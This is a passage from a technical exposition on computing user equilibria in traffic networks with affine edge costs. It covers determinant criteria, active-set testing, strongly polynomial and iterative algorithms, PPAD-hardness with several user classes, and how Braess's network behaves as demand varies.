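The criterion can also be read off a formula. *Associate submersions and qualitative properties of nonlinear circuits with implicit characteristics* (2019) shows that the equations of a circuit determine a solution locally if a certain sum over spanning trees is not zero. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the vertices without containing a cycle. For affine edge costs, the sum gives the determinant of the full matrix $M$, up to sign:

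$$|\det M| = \sum_{T} \ \prod_{e \in A \setminus T} a_e ,$$

where $T$ runs over the spanning trees in $A$, and each contributes the product of the slopes of the edges outside it. Since no slope is negative, terms cannot cancel. The determinant is nonzero exactly when some spanning tree contains all the constant edges, and in a connected $A$ such a tree exists exactly when the constant edges contain no cycle.

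Braess's network with all five edges has eight spanning trees, each of which leaves out two edges. Seven of the products are 1 or 10. The eighth is 100, from the tree that leaves out both edges of slope 10. The sum is

$$100 + 4 \cdot 10 + 3 \cdot 1 = 143 .$$

This agrees with the Laplacian, since 143 is the product of the five slopes, 100, times the determinant of $\hat L$, 1.43.

### The same conditions for circuits

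In the electrical reading, a constant edge is a voltage source without resistance, and an edge outside $A$ is a current source with zero current. To guarantee a unique solution, *A Structural Analysis of Field/Circuit Coupled Problems* (2018) assumes that a circuit has no loop made only of voltage sources and no cutset (a set of edges whose removal splits the circuit in two) made only of current sources. The loop condition is the no-cycle criterion, and the cutset condition means that the edges of $A$ connect all the vertices. *Generalized Circuit Elements* (2019) expresses both as conditions on the rank of incidence matrices.

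*Dissections of a metal rectangle* (2010) illustrates the circulation in the proof with a superconducting ring, where current can flow without a voltage. If the ring had any positive resistance, the term $a_e z_e^2$ would represent energy lost with no source to replace it.

We can also approach a constant edge as a limit, by letting its slope shrink to zero. Klimm and Warode show that the Laplacian then grows without bound but its inverse converges. Let $i_e$ be the edge's share of a unit current before the change, $a_e$ its slope, and $r_e$ the effective resistance between its ends. In the limit, its share becomes

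$$\frac{a_e i_e}{r_e} .$$

For the edge $u \to w$ in Braess's network, $a_e i_e = -9/13$ and $r_e = 11/13$, so the share changes from $-9/13$ to $-9/11$. A direct calculation gives the same answer. With slope zero on $u \to w$, the potentials at $u$ and $w$ are equal under a unit current, so $s \to u$ carries $1/11$ and $u \to t$ carries $10/11$. The difference of $9/11$ must flow from $w$ to $u$, against the direction of the edge.

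If we make edges constant one at a time, the formula fails when $r_e = 0$. This happens when constant edges already connect the two ends of $e$, so making $e$ constant would complete a cycle of constant edges.

### Four examples

The textbook version of Braess's network has costs $x$ on $s \to u$ and $w \to t$, 1 on $u \to t$ and $s \to w$, and 0 on $u \to w$, with a demand of 1. Three of its five edges are constant, so we cannot form the Laplacian. But the constant edges form a single chain from $s$ through $w$ and $u$ to $t$ if we ignore the arrows, and a chain has no cycle. With all five edges in $A$, the constant edges give

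$$\pi_w = 1, \qquad \pi_u = \pi_w = 1, \qquad \pi_t = \pi_u + 1 = 2 .$$

The flows on $s \to u$ and $w \to t$ are then both 1, and flow balance gives 1 on $u \to w$ and 0 on the other two edges. Everyone takes the middle path at a cost of 2. The determinant is 1 because only one spanning tree contains all three constant edges, and the two edges it leaves out each have slope 1.

Now take two parallel roads with constant costs $b_1$ and $b_2$. The equations are

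$$\pi_t = b_1, \qquad \pi_t = b_2, \qquad x_1 + x_2 = d .$$

If $b_1 = b_2$, every split of the demand is a solution, and if $b_1 \ne b_2$, there is none. The electrical counterpart, which *Simulating Nonlinear Resistive Networks using a Behavioral Splitting* (2026) uses as an example, is a pair of ideal voltage sources in parallel. When $b_1 \ne b_2$, the network still has an equilibrium, in which everyone takes the lower-cost road. The equations have no solution because $A$ contains both roads, which cannot both be active. With only the lower-cost road in $A$, the system has one solution.

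The equilibrium can be unique even when the linear system is singular. An earlier example had a direct edge from $s$ to $t$ with cost $x$, an edge from $s$ to $v$ with cost $x$, and two parallel edges from $v$ to $t$ with constant cost 1. At demand 1, everyone takes the direct edge, but all four edges are active. The two constant-cost edges form a cycle, so the matrix is singular. The equations give $\pi_v = 0$, $\pi_t = 1$ and a flow of 1 on the direct edge, but they allow flows of $q$ and $-q$ on the two constant-cost edges for any $q$. Only $q = 0$ makes both flows nonnegative, so the equilibrium is unique.

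If the matrix for the true active set is invertible, the equilibrium edge flows are unique, because all equilibria have the same active set and satisfy the same equations.

We can always avoid the singularity by choosing a smaller $A$. Suppose that some constant edges in the active set $A$ of an equilibrium form a cycle. We can shift traffic around the cycle, in a direction that reduces the flow on at least one edge, until an edge is empty. The edge costs do not change, so the flow is still an equilibrium. We then remove the empty edge from $A$, which remains connected because the rest of the cycle still joins the ends of that edge. Repeating this eventually leaves no cycle of constant edges. Every network in which $s$ can reach all vertices therefore has at least one equilibrium that is the only solution of its linear system. In the last example, dropping one of the two constant roads is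 enough.

The path equations can be singular even when all slopes are positive. Return to the two pairs of parallel roads in a row, where every road costs $x$ and the demand is 2. The matrix $C^{\top} D\,C$ is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix},$$

with the paths in the order upper–upper, upper–lower, lower–upper, lower–lower. Multiplying it by $(1, -1, -1, 1)$ gives zero. This is the direction in which the path flows of this network can change without affecting any edge flow. The system for the potentials has no such problem:

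$$\begin{bmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \pi_v \\ \pi_t \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

has the single solution $\pi_v = 1$, $\pi_t = 2$, and every road carries 1 unit.

The path system has at most one solution exactly when the demand and the flows on edges with positive slope together determine the path flows. Wang and colleagues need an invertible system to prove that costs vary smoothly with demand, even when some edges have constant costs. They split each change in the path flows into a part that leaves the flow on every positive-slope edge unchanged and a part orthogonal to all such changes. They hold the first part fixed and solve for the second, which gives an invertible matrix.

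### A unique solution may not be an equilibrium

An invertible system can have a solution that violates the inequalities. In the textbook version of Braess's network, the constant edges fix all the potentials, so the equations give $\lambda = 2$ at every demand. At demand $1/2$, the solution has a flow of 1 on each of $s \to u$ and $w \to t$, which is twice the total traffic, and a flow of $-1/2$ on each of $u \to t$ and $s \to w$. In the actual equilibrium, all traffic takes the middle path at a cost of 1.

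We can count how often this happens in Braess's original network. Besides the full set of five edges, there are five connected sets with four edges and eight with three, the spanning trees. All slopes are positive, so each of these 14 sets gives a system with exactly one solution. At demand 6, only the full set gives the equilibrium, since all five edges carry traffic there. The other 13 solutions all leave out an edge that costs less than the potential difference between its ends, and three of them also have a negative flow on $u \to w$:

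| Edges in $A$ | Flow on $u \to w$ | An edge left out | Its cost | Potential difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle path only | 6 | $u \to t$ | 50 | 76 |
| All except $u \to t$ | 3.83 | $u \to t$ | 50 | 73.8 |
| All except $s \to u$ | $-1.67$ | $s \to u$ | 0 | 47.7 |
| $s \to w$, $u \to w$, $u \to t$ | $-6$ | $s \to u$ | 0 | 52 |

The set in the last row connects $s$ to $t$ only if traffic travels backward along $u \to w$, from $w$ to $u$. The equations allow this, and the congestion term on $u \to w$ is $-6$, which lowers the edge's cost from 10 to 4.

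Several edge sets can also give the same equilibrium. In the textbook network with demand 1, the edges of the middle path alone give the same flows and potentials as all five edges, because $u \to t$ and $s \to w$ carry no flow and each has a cost equal to the potential difference between its endpoints.

### Exact solutions

If the slopes, offsets and demand are rational numbers, an invertible system has a rational solution, since elimination uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Every network with such data has an equilibrium determined by an invertible system, so it has an equilibrium with rational edge flows. With costs that are not affine, the equilibrium flows can be irrational. For example, if one road costs $x^2$ at flow $x$, a parallel road always costs 2, and the demand is 2, the equilibrium flow on the first road is $\sqrt{2}$.

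Cramer's rule expresses each unknown as a quotient of two determinants, with $\det M$ as the denominator. If all the data are whole numbers, so are both determinants. For Braess's network with all five edges in $A$ and a whole-number demand, every flow and potential is therefore a multiple of $1/143$. A nonzero flow must be at least $1/143$ in size, so an approximate solution with an error below $1/286$ on each edge shows which flows are exactly zero.

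For larger networks, Hadamard's inequality bounds the determinant without computing it. If the matrix has $\tau$ rows and no entry larger than $B$ in absolute value, then

$$|\det M| \le B^{\tau}\,\tau^{\tau/2} .$$

For Braess's network, with $B = 10$ and $\tau = 8$, this gives a bound of about $4 \cdot 10^{11}$, far above the actual value of 143. But the number of digits grows only a little faster than the size of the network. In the street grid of 10 by 10 blocks, which has 340 unknowns, whole-number slopes of at most 10 give denominators of at most 771 digits. Griesbach and colleagues apply the same two results to drivers who are unsure about the demand. They show that the beliefs at which the active set changes are fractions of bounded size, so each one either equals a given belief or differs from it by at least some minimum amount. This keeps the running time of their algorithm polynomial.

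### Very small slopes

An invertible matrix can still cause numerical problems in floating-point arithmetic. A slope close to zero causes them in two ways, one of which we can avoid by solving a different form of the equations.

The avoidable trouble comes from eliminating the flows. The reduced Laplacian contains $1/a_e$, so one tiny slope puts huge numbers next to ordinary ones. A common measure of the damage is the condition number, which bounds how much the solution can magnify relative errors in the right-hand side. Here we take it to be the largest row sum of absolute values in the matrix, times the same quantity for its inverse. For Braess's network with different slopes on $u \to w$, this gives approximately:

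| Slope of $u \to w$ | Reduced Laplacian | Full matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 90 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 7,300,000 | 77 |
| 0 | undefined | 77 |

Even with accurate potentials, we may lose precision when we compute the flow $(\pi_w - \pi_v - b_e)/a_e$. Standard double-precision numbers store a potential of about 90 with an error of around $10^{-14}$. Dividing by a slope of $10^{-6}$ turns this into a harmless error of $10^{-8}$ in the flow, but dividing by a slope of $10^{-12}$ turns it into an error of $10^{-2}$. The full matrix avoids this division because it keeps the flows as unknowns. Klimm and Warode face the same sensitivity when they change the data slightly to break ties. With constant edges, a tiny change in the potentials can cause an enormous change in the flows, so they change the flows instead, which in effect shifts the cost functions.

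The full matrix does not help if edges with tiny slopes form a cycle, because it is then nearly singular. For example, if two parallel roads each cost $1 + 0.001x$ and the demand is 1, half of the traffic takes each road at equilibrium. If the offset of one road is actually 1.001, all the traffic takes the other road. An error of a tenth of a percent in the offset moves half of all drivers, and no numerical method can prevent this, because both answers are correct for their data. The equilibrium cost changes only from 1.0005 to 1.001.

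## Finding the active edges

Once we know the active edges, a single linear system gives the equilibrium. But in a network with $m$ edges, any of $2^m$ sets could be the active set. Braess's network has only 32 such sets, so we could try them all by hand. The street grid of 10 by 10 blocks has 220 edges and therefore about $10^{66}$ sets.

### Testing a candidate

To test a candidate set $A$, we solve its linear system and check that no edge in $A$ has negative flow and that no edge outside $A$ costs less than the difference between the potentials of its endpoints. A solution that passes both checks is an equilibrium, because every path then costs at least $\pi_t$ and every path with traffic costs exactly $\pi_t$.

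Braess's network can fail either check. With all five edges in $A$ and a demand of 10, the equations give a negative flow, $-10/13$, on $u \to w$. With only the outer paths in $A$ and a demand of 6, they give the 3–3 split, which fails the other check because $u \to w$ costs 10, less than the potential difference of 23 between its endpoints.

In both cases the failed check identifies the right correction. Removing $u \to w$ at demand 10 leaves 5 units on each outer path, at a cost of 105, and this solution passes because $u \to w$ costs 10 and the potential difference is only 5. Adding $u \to w$ at demand 6 gives the equilibrium, with 2 units on each path. But such corrections can be wrong. If $A$ contains every edge except $s \to u$ and the demand is 6, the flow on $u \to w$ is $-1.67$, although this edge carries 2 units at equilibrium. A negative flow therefore doesn't prove that an edge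 is inactive. Repeatedly removing and adding edges in this way also isn't guaranteed to avoid sets we have already tried.

If the system is singular, one solution may fail the test while another passes. We then have to solve the equations and inequalities together, which is a linear programming problem. Meunier and Pradeau (2014), in *Computing Solutions of the Multiclass Network Equilibrium Problem with Affine Cost Functions*, point out that this takes polynomial time for any given candidate set. Any set works if it contains all the edges with traffic and only active edges, so we don't have to guess the active set exactly.

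Meunier and Pradeau also reduce the number of candidates. If all slopes are positive, an edge carries traffic at equilibrium exactly when $\pi_w - \pi_v > b_e$. Each edge divides the space of possible potentials in two, and together the edges divide it into regions. All potentials in a region give the same candidate, so we need to test only one set per region. For 20 parallel roads with different offsets, the only unknown potential is $\lambda$, and the offsets divide its possible values into 21 intervals, which leaves 21 candidates out of more than a million sets. With $n$ vertices, the number of regions grows at most like $m^{n-1}$, which is polynomial if $n$ is fixed, but for the street grid the exponent is 120.

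### Minimising the potential

We can avoid the search because the equilibrium minimises the Beckmann potential, and this minimisation is a convex quadratic program. Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan showed around 1980 that such programs can be solved exactly in time polynomial in the number of digits in the data.

An approximate minimum is enough to tell which edges carry traffic. In Braess's network with a whole-number demand, we only need to know each flow to within $1/286$, as we saw for the full set of five edges. This also holds for the other candidate sets, whose determinants are smaller. By the earlier bound $|y_e - x_e| \le \sqrt{2\delta/a_e}$, any flow whose potential is within $\delta = 6 \cdot 10^{-6}$ of the minimum is accurate enough. We then put the used edges in $A$, leave out any vertices they don't reach, and solve the linear system to get the exact flows.

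The running time of such methods depends on how many digits the slopes, offsets and demand have. A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this. It uses only the four basic arithmetic operations and comparisons, the number of steps is at most polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, and the length of the intermediate results stays polynomial in the length of the input. *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for a Class of Minimum-Cost Flow Problems* (Végh, 2011) gave the first such algorithm for flows with separable convex quadratic objectives, such as the Beckmann potential with affine costs. It needs on the order of $m^4 \log m$ operations.

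Végh's algorithm finds the edges with traffic one at a time:

1. Send traffic through the network in portions of size $\Delta$, each along a cheapest path, where the cost of an edge is what it would be with $\Delta$ more units of flow. When no more portions of this size can be sent, halve $\Delta$ and continue.
2. If an edge carries more than $(2n+m+1)\Delta$ units at the end of such a phase, add it to a set $F$ of revealed edges. Later phases move such small portions that they could never empty this edge, so it must carry traffic at equilibrium. For Braess's network, the threshold is $14\Delta$.
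3. When $F$ has grown, solve the linear system with $F$ in place of $A$, as if no edges were missing. If $F$ doesn't yet connect $s$ to $t$, adjust the demands slightly so that a solution exists.
4. If the result is not the equilibrium, compute the portion size for which it would be an acceptable starting point. If this is less than $\Delta/2$, continue from there with the new flow.

The jumps in the last step make the algorithm strongly polynomial. They ensure that a new edge appears in $F$ within $O(\log n)$ phases, and this can happen at most $m$ times. Without the jumps, the number of halvings would depend on the ratio of the demand to the smallest flow.

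Positive slopes make the problem harder than the classical one with constant costs. When costs are constant, an edge with flow fixes the potential difference between its endpoints, so an algorithm can merge the endpoints into one vertex and continue on a smaller network. With a positive slope, the potential difference also depends on the flow, which we don't know yet, so Végh has to keep all revealed edges in the linear system.

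This kind of result does not extend much beyond affine costs. Végh cites Hochbaum's theorem that no strongly polynomial algorithm can even approximate the solution for general polynomial objectives of degree three or more, which correspond to edge costs of degree two or more. This holds even for parallel roads.

*Extending Tardos's Theorem to Separable Convex Quadratic Programming* (Cui, Li and Miao, 2026) extends the result to other constraints, including those for traffic with several origins and destinations on shared roads. Their algorithm also reveals variables one at a time, using a subroutine that finds a point near an optimum, and they credit the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol with discovering its construction.

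If high accuracy is enough, some algorithms have much better bounds. *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that minimises any separable convex objective in time $m^{1+o(1)}$, where the exponent approaches 1 as the network grows. The algorithm repeatedly shifts flow around a cycle that gives a large improvement relative to its length, and uses a special data structure to find each cycle quickly. High accuracy may still not be enough to identify every empty edge. For the street grid, the general bound on denominators has 771 digits, so it doesn't rule out extremely small flows, although they are unlikely in practice.

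### Lemke's method

Another approach works directly with the equilibrium conditions. Let $\mu_e = c_e(x_e) - (\pi_w - \pi_v)$ be the time that a driver would waste by using edge $e = (v,w)$. At equilibrium, flow balances at every vertex and every edge satisfies

$$x_e \ge 0, \qquad \mu_e \ge 0, \qquad x_e\,\mu_e = 0 .$$

With affine costs, every condition except the last is linear, so the conditions form a linear complementarity problem. Choosing $A$ amounts to deciding, for each edge, whether $x_e$ or $\mu_e$ is zero.

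In 1965, Carlton Lemke published an algorithm for such problems that changes this choice for one edge at a time. *A Lemke-like algorithm for the Multiclass Network Equilibrium Problem* (Meunier and Pradeau, 2013) adapts it to traffic networks. The adapted algorithm adds an artificial variable $\omega \ge 0$, which acts like a toll, to the costs of some edges. If the toll is high enough, an equilibrium is easy to find. The algorithm starts from that equilibrium and follows it until the toll is zero.

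In Braess's network with demand 6, we can put the toll on $w \to t$ and $u \to w$:

- If $\omega$ is above 66, everyone takes $s \to u \to t$ at a cost of 116. A driver could reach $w$ at a cost of 50, but would then have to pay the toll to get to $t$.
- At $\omega = 66$, the edge $w \to t$ becomes active. As the toll falls further, traffic moves to $s \to w \to t$.
- At $\omega = 26/3$, about 2.6 units have moved, and $u \to w$ becomes active too.
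- At $\omega = 0$, there are 2 units on each path, which is the equilibrium without tolls.

Between these changes the flows and potentials are linear in $\omega$, so each step takes only a little linear algebra. When two edges become active at the same $\omega$, we need a rule for which one to add first. For example, if we start with everyone on the middle path and put the toll on $u \to t$ and $s \to w$, both edges become active at $\omega = 26$.

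Asmuth, Eaves and Peterson (1977), in *Computing Economic Equilibria on Affine Networks with Lemke's Algorithm*, proved that the algorithm works in a related model, in which goods move between places whose prices depend on local supply. For a single good, their theorem requires only that no slope is negative. In finitely many steps, the algorithm then either finds an equilibrium or shows that there is none. If all the slopes of the shipping costs are positive, it always finds one. Unlike the potential, their approach doesn't require one good's effect on another's cost to be the same in both directions.

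In 1978, Katta Murty constructed linear complementarity problems on which Lemke's algorithm takes a finite but exponentially large number of steps. Klimm and Warode see another drawback in the algorithm's intermediate solutions, which are not equilibria of the original network. Their method varies the demand instead of an artificial variable, so every intermediate solution is an equilibrium for some demand.

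### The Frank–Wolfe method

A planner's network often has tens of thousands of edges. For $m = 10{,}000$, the bound on Végh's algorithm is above $10^{16}$ operations, so planners have mostly relied on simpler methods that approach the equilibrium gradually. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* describes the Frank–Wolfe method as the most common of these in practice for several decades.

Each iteration starts from a flow $x$ that meets the demand. We freeze the edge costs, find a cheapest path, and let $y$ be the flow that sends all the traffic down that path. If everyone switched to it, it would usually become congested, so we move only a fraction $\theta$ of the way from $x$ to $y$. The best fraction is the one that minimises the potential, and for affine costs it has a simple formula:

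$$\theta = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\sum_e c_e(x_e)(x_e - y_e)}{\sum_e a_e (x_e - y_e)^2}\right\}.$$

The numerator is the total time that drivers would save by switching if costs stayed the same. It is positive unless $x$ is already an equilibrium, so every iteration lowers the potential.

For Braess's network with demand 6, we start with all the traffic on the middle path, which has the lowest cost when the network is empty. With this traffic, the middle path costs 136 and each outer path costs 110. We choose $s \to u \to t$ as the target. The formula gives $\theta = 156/432 \approx 0.36$, which moves 2.17 units to it. The two used paths then cost 112.2, and $s \to w \to t$ has the lowest cost, at 88.3. The second iteration has $\theta = 143/462.3 \approx 0.31$ and moves this fraction of the traffic on each used path to $s \to w \to t$.

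| | $s \to u \to t$ | $s \to w \to t$ | Middle path | Potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 6 | 438 |
| After 1 iteration | 2.17 | 0 | 3.83 | 409.8 |
| After 2 iterations | 1.50 | 1.86 | 2.65 | 387.7 |
| Equilibrium | 2 | 2 | 2 | 386 |

The method is popular because each iteration needs only one shortest-path computation and no list of paths. But it becomes slow when the equilibrium leaves some paths empty. Suppose the demand is 10, so that nobody uses the middle path at equilibrium, and we again start with everyone on it. Each iteration removes only a fraction $\theta$ of the traffic on this path, so the method can't empty it unless $\theta = 1$. After five iterations, 1.6 units are left. The fraction also shrinks as we approach the equilibrium. With $z$ units left on the middle path, $\theta$ is about $z/55$, so about 55/k units remain after a large number $k$ of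 iterations. Getting down to 0.001 units takes about 55,000 iterations.

The method of successive averages is cruder than Frank–Wolfe but needs fewer iterations here. It uses the same targets and always moves the fraction $1/(k+1)$ in iteration $k$, regardless of the potential. This leaves exactly $10/(k+1)$ units on the middle path, so the method needs only 9,999 iterations. Frank–Wolfe takes the best step in each iteration, but those steps don't form the best sequence. This case is unusual, and according to the textbook, successive averages is generally uncompetitive.

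Moving traffic directly from one path to another helps much more. If we move $\varepsilon$ units from $P$ to $Q$, the difference between their costs falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the slopes on the edges that lie on only one of them, so we can calculate exactly how much to move to make the costs equal. With demand 10, we first move 5.83 units from the middle path to $s \to u \to t$. The middle path then costs so much more than $s \to w \to t$ that we move all of its remaining 4.17 units there. Finally, we move 0.83 units from $s \to u \to t$ to $s \to w \to t$, which gives the exact equilibrium of 5 units on each. Path-based algorithms use moves like these, but they must store the flow on every used path.

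Researchers are also still improving the Frank–Wolfe method. *Progressive Lower Bound Evaluation for Urban Road Renovation Scheduling* (2026) uses a conjugate version, which takes earlier search directions into account and converges faster. In *Stochastic Origin Frank-Wolfe for traffic assignment*, Ignashin, Yarmoshik and Raigorodskii (2025) update the traffic from only some of the origins in each iteration, and their method clearly outperforms the classical one on large networks. It offers no advantage with a single origin, because each update would cover all the traffic.

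### How good is an approximate solution?

We can't simply compare a flow's potential with the minimum, because we don't know the minimum. Nor is it safe to stop when the flows barely change, since the algorithm may only be slow or have a bug. A better measure is the gap between what drivers pay and what they would pay on a cheapest path at the current edge costs:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_e c_e(x_e)\,x_e - d\,\pi_t .$$

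The total time that drivers waste is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Dividing it by $d$ gives the average per driver, and dividing it by $d\,\pi_t$ gives the relative gap. In the example with demand 6, the average driver wastes 26 units of time at the start, 23.8 after one iteration and 4.0 after two. The relative gap goes from 24% to 27% and then to 4.3%, so it can rise even though the potential falls.

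The earlier formula for $\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)$ also shows that $\Phi(x)$ exceeds the minimum potential by at most the gap. After two iterations the gap is 23.7, but the potential is only 1.7 above the minimum.

According to the textbook, a relative gap between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$ is small enough for most practical purposes. Guaranteeing that we can identify the used edges requires a smaller gap. In Braess's network with demand 6, the condition $\delta < 6 \cdot 10^{-6}$ corresponds to a relative gap of about $10^{-8}$.

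Planners often care more about total travel cost than about individual edges. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, consider flows in which every used path costs at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times as much as a cheapest one. For affine costs and small $\varepsilon$, they prove that the relative difference between the total cost of such a flow and that of an exact equilibrium is at most about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

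They prove this for polynomial costs, but for affine costs a short argument is enough. Let $x$ be the equilibrium, with total cost $C$, and let $x'$ be the approximate one, with total cost $C'$. At the edge costs of $x'$, the flow $x$ would cost some other amount $C - T$. Since no flow can cost less than it would on cheapest paths, $C' \le (1+\varepsilon)(C - T)$. The variational inequality for $x$ gives

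$$D = \sum_e a_e (x'_e - x_e)^2 \ \le\ C' - (C - T) \ \le\ \varepsilon\,(C - T).$$

Because $T = \sum_e a_e x_e (x_e - x'_e)$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also gives $T^2 \le C D$. Hence $T^2 \le \varepsilon\, C\,(C - T)$, so $|T|$ is at most about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,C$. Since $C'$ lies between $C - T$ and $(1+\varepsilon)(C - T)$, it differs from $C$ by not much more than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,C$.

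The argument uses only the total cost of $x'$, not the cost of each path, so it also holds if $\varepsilon$ is the relative gap. A relative gap of $10^{-4}$ therefore guarantees the total cost to within about 1%, and $10^{-6}$ to within about 0.1%.

The square root is unavoidable in general. Cheng and Jiang give an example in which a demand of 1 passes through ten stages in a row, each with two parallel roads of cost $x$ and 1. At equilibrium, everyone takes the road of cost $x$ in every stage, and the total cost is 10. If instead a different tenth of the drivers takes the constant-cost road in each stage, the other roads cost 0.9 each. Every driver's path then costs $9 \cdot 0.9 + 1 = 9.1$, while the lowest-cost path costs 9. Each driver's cost is only about 1% above the minimum, but the total cost is 9% lower than at equilibrium.

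The shape of the network matters too. A series-parallel network is one we can build from single edges by repeatedly joining networks end to end or side by side. If its longest path has $h$ edges, Cheng and Jiang show that the total cost can fall by a fraction of at most about $h\varepsilon$ and rise by at most $\varepsilon$. Braess's network isn't series-parallel, and in larger networks of the same type the change can be of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ even though no path has more than three edges.

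### When classes of users have different costs

All the polynomial algorithms above rely on the potential. If only the offsets differ between classes of users, we can still find an equilibrium by minimising a convex quadratic function. If the slopes differ too, so that congestion affects some users more strongly than others, this approach does not work in general, and there may be several equilibria with different costs. Klimm and Warode (2020) proved in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* that finding an equilibrium is then PPAD-complete.

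PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists because a path must have an end. The path runs through a huge but finite set of states, each with at most one predecessor and one successor, and begins at a known state with no predecessor. Following the path never leads back to an earlier state, because that state would then have two predecessors, or the start would have one. So we eventually reach a state with no successor, which is a solution. Each step is easy to compute, but the number of steps may be exponential in the size of the input. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD reduces to it. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given by a table of payoffs is also PPAD-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for traffic with several classes would therefore give one for these games, and none is known.

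Traffic fits this description through Lemke's method, where each state gives a candidate set of edges for each class and each pivot leads to the next state. Meunier and Pradeau had used the linear complementarity form to show that the problem is in PPAD, but left open whether it is PPAD-complete. *Complexity and Parametric Computation* proved that it is by encoding two-player games with payoffs of 0 and 1 as congestion games.

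Other variants of the model have similar complexity. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) shows that the problem with several classes remains in PPAD for piecewise linear costs if there are no free cycles. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (Griesbach, Harks and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the cost of a road can also depend on the traffic on other roads, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. This holds even on parallel roads with linear costs.

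With several classes, we can still use linear programming to check easily whether an equilibrium matches a given set of edges for each class. Meunier and Pradeau's division of the potentials into regions also still works, and it gives a polynomial algorithm if the numbers of vertices and classes are both fixed. However, with $K$ classes the number of regions can grow like $(K^2 m)^{K(n-1)}$, so the exponent is already 18 for two classes and ten vertices.

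## How the equilibrium changes with demand

In Braess's network, all traffic takes the middle path at demand 2, all three paths carry traffic at demand 6, and the middle path is empty at demand 10. We found these equilibria one at a time, but a short list of linear formulas gives the equilibrium at every demand.

### Why there are finitely many pieces

As long as the active set $A$ stays the same, the demand $d$ appears in the linear system only in the balance equation at $t$. So if the system has exactly one solution, every flow and potential is an affine function of $d$. The flow on edge $e$ changes at the rate $i_e$, the edge's share of a unit current, and the equilibrium cost is $\lambda = Rd + h$.

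If an active set occurs at two demands, it also occurs at every demand between them. Suppose the equilibria at demands $d_1$ and $d_2$ both have active set $A$. We average their flows, and likewise their vertex potentials, with weights $1-\theta$ and $\theta$. The averaged flow meets the demand $(1-\theta)d_1 + \theta d_2$. On each edge in $A$, the cost equals the potential difference in both equilibria, and because costs are affine, the same holds for the average. Each edge outside $A$ is empty in both equilibria and costs more than the potential difference, so this also holds for the average. The averaged flow is therefore an equilibrium with active set $A$.

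Each active set thus belongs to a single interval of demands, which may be just one point. There are at most $2^m$ active sets, so the active set changes at only finitely many demands, the breakpoints. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019) prove this in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand*, using sets of cheapest paths instead of sets of edges. The argument doesn't require positive slopes. If some edges have constant costs, there may be many equilibrium flows at one demand, and Verbree and Cherukuri show that the set of these flows then changes affinely between breakpoints.

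### The equilibrium cost never falls

Let $x$ be an equilibrium flow at demand $d$ with cost $\lambda$, and $x'$ one at demand $d'$ with cost $\lambda'$. The argument for the variational inequality also works if the two demands differ. At the edge costs of $x$, the flow $x'$ costs at least $\lambda d'$ in total, while $x$ costs exactly $\lambda d$. Hence

$$\sum_e c_e(x_e)(x'_e - x_e) \ge \lambda\,(d' - d).$$

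Exchanging the two equilibria gives a similar inequality, and adding both gives

$$(\lambda' - \lambda)(d' - d) \ \ge\ \sum_e a_e (x'_e - x_e)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so $\lambda' \ge \lambda$ whenever $d' > d$. For $d' = d$, the inequality above is the one we used to prove uniqueness.

It also shows that $\lambda$ is continuous. As $d'$ approaches $d$, the cost $\lambda'$ stays bounded, so the left-hand side goes to zero. The flows on all edges with positive slope then converge, and so do all edge costs. Since $\lambda$ is the cost of a cheapest path at these edge costs, it converges too.

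The cost can stay flat over a range of demands, but only while the flow on every edge with positive slope stays the same. This happens in the textbook version of Braess's network, where only $s \to u$ and $w \to t$ have positive slopes. For every demand between 1 and 2, these two edges carry 1 unit each and $\lambda = 2$. Each extra unit of demand adds one unit of flow to each edge of constant cost 1 and removes one unit from the zero-cost edge.

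Cominetti and colleagues credit Hall (1978) with the result that more demand never lowers the equilibrium cost. With several origin-destination pairs, this result holds only for the pair whose demand rises. Fisk (1979) observed that the extra traffic can lower the equilibrium cost for another pair.

### Braess's network at every demand

The network has two breakpoints, at $d = 40/11 \approx 3.64$ and $d = 80/9 \approx 8.89$:

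| Demand | $s \to u$ and $w \to t$ | $u \to t$ and $s \to w$ | $u \to w$ | $\lambda$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to $40/11$ | $d$ | 0 | $d$ | $21d + 10$ |
| $40/11$ to $80/9$ | $(2d+40)/13$ | $(11d-40)/13$ | $(80-9d)/13$ | $(31d+1010)/13$ |
| $80/9$ and above | $d/2$ | $d/2$ | 0 | $5.5d + 50$ |

When demand $d$ is low, all traffic takes the middle path, and travelling from $s$ to $w$ through $u$ takes $11d + 10$. At $d = 40/11$ this equals 50, the time on the direct edge from $s$ to $w$ when it is empty. The route from $u$ to $t$ through $w$ ties with the direct edge from $u$ to $t$ at the same demand, so both outer paths come into use as demand rises further.

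From then on, the flow on $u \to w$ falls. Each extra unit of demand adds $11/13$ of a unit to each outer path and removes $9/13$ of a unit from the middle path. The middle path uses both edges of slope 10, so congestion on them affects it most, and drivers leave it for the long roads with slope 1. At $d = 80/9$ the middle path is empty, and it stays empty at all higher demands. Traffic on $u \to w$ therefore peaks at a demand of 3.64, and counts taken only at rush hour might show no traffic on it.

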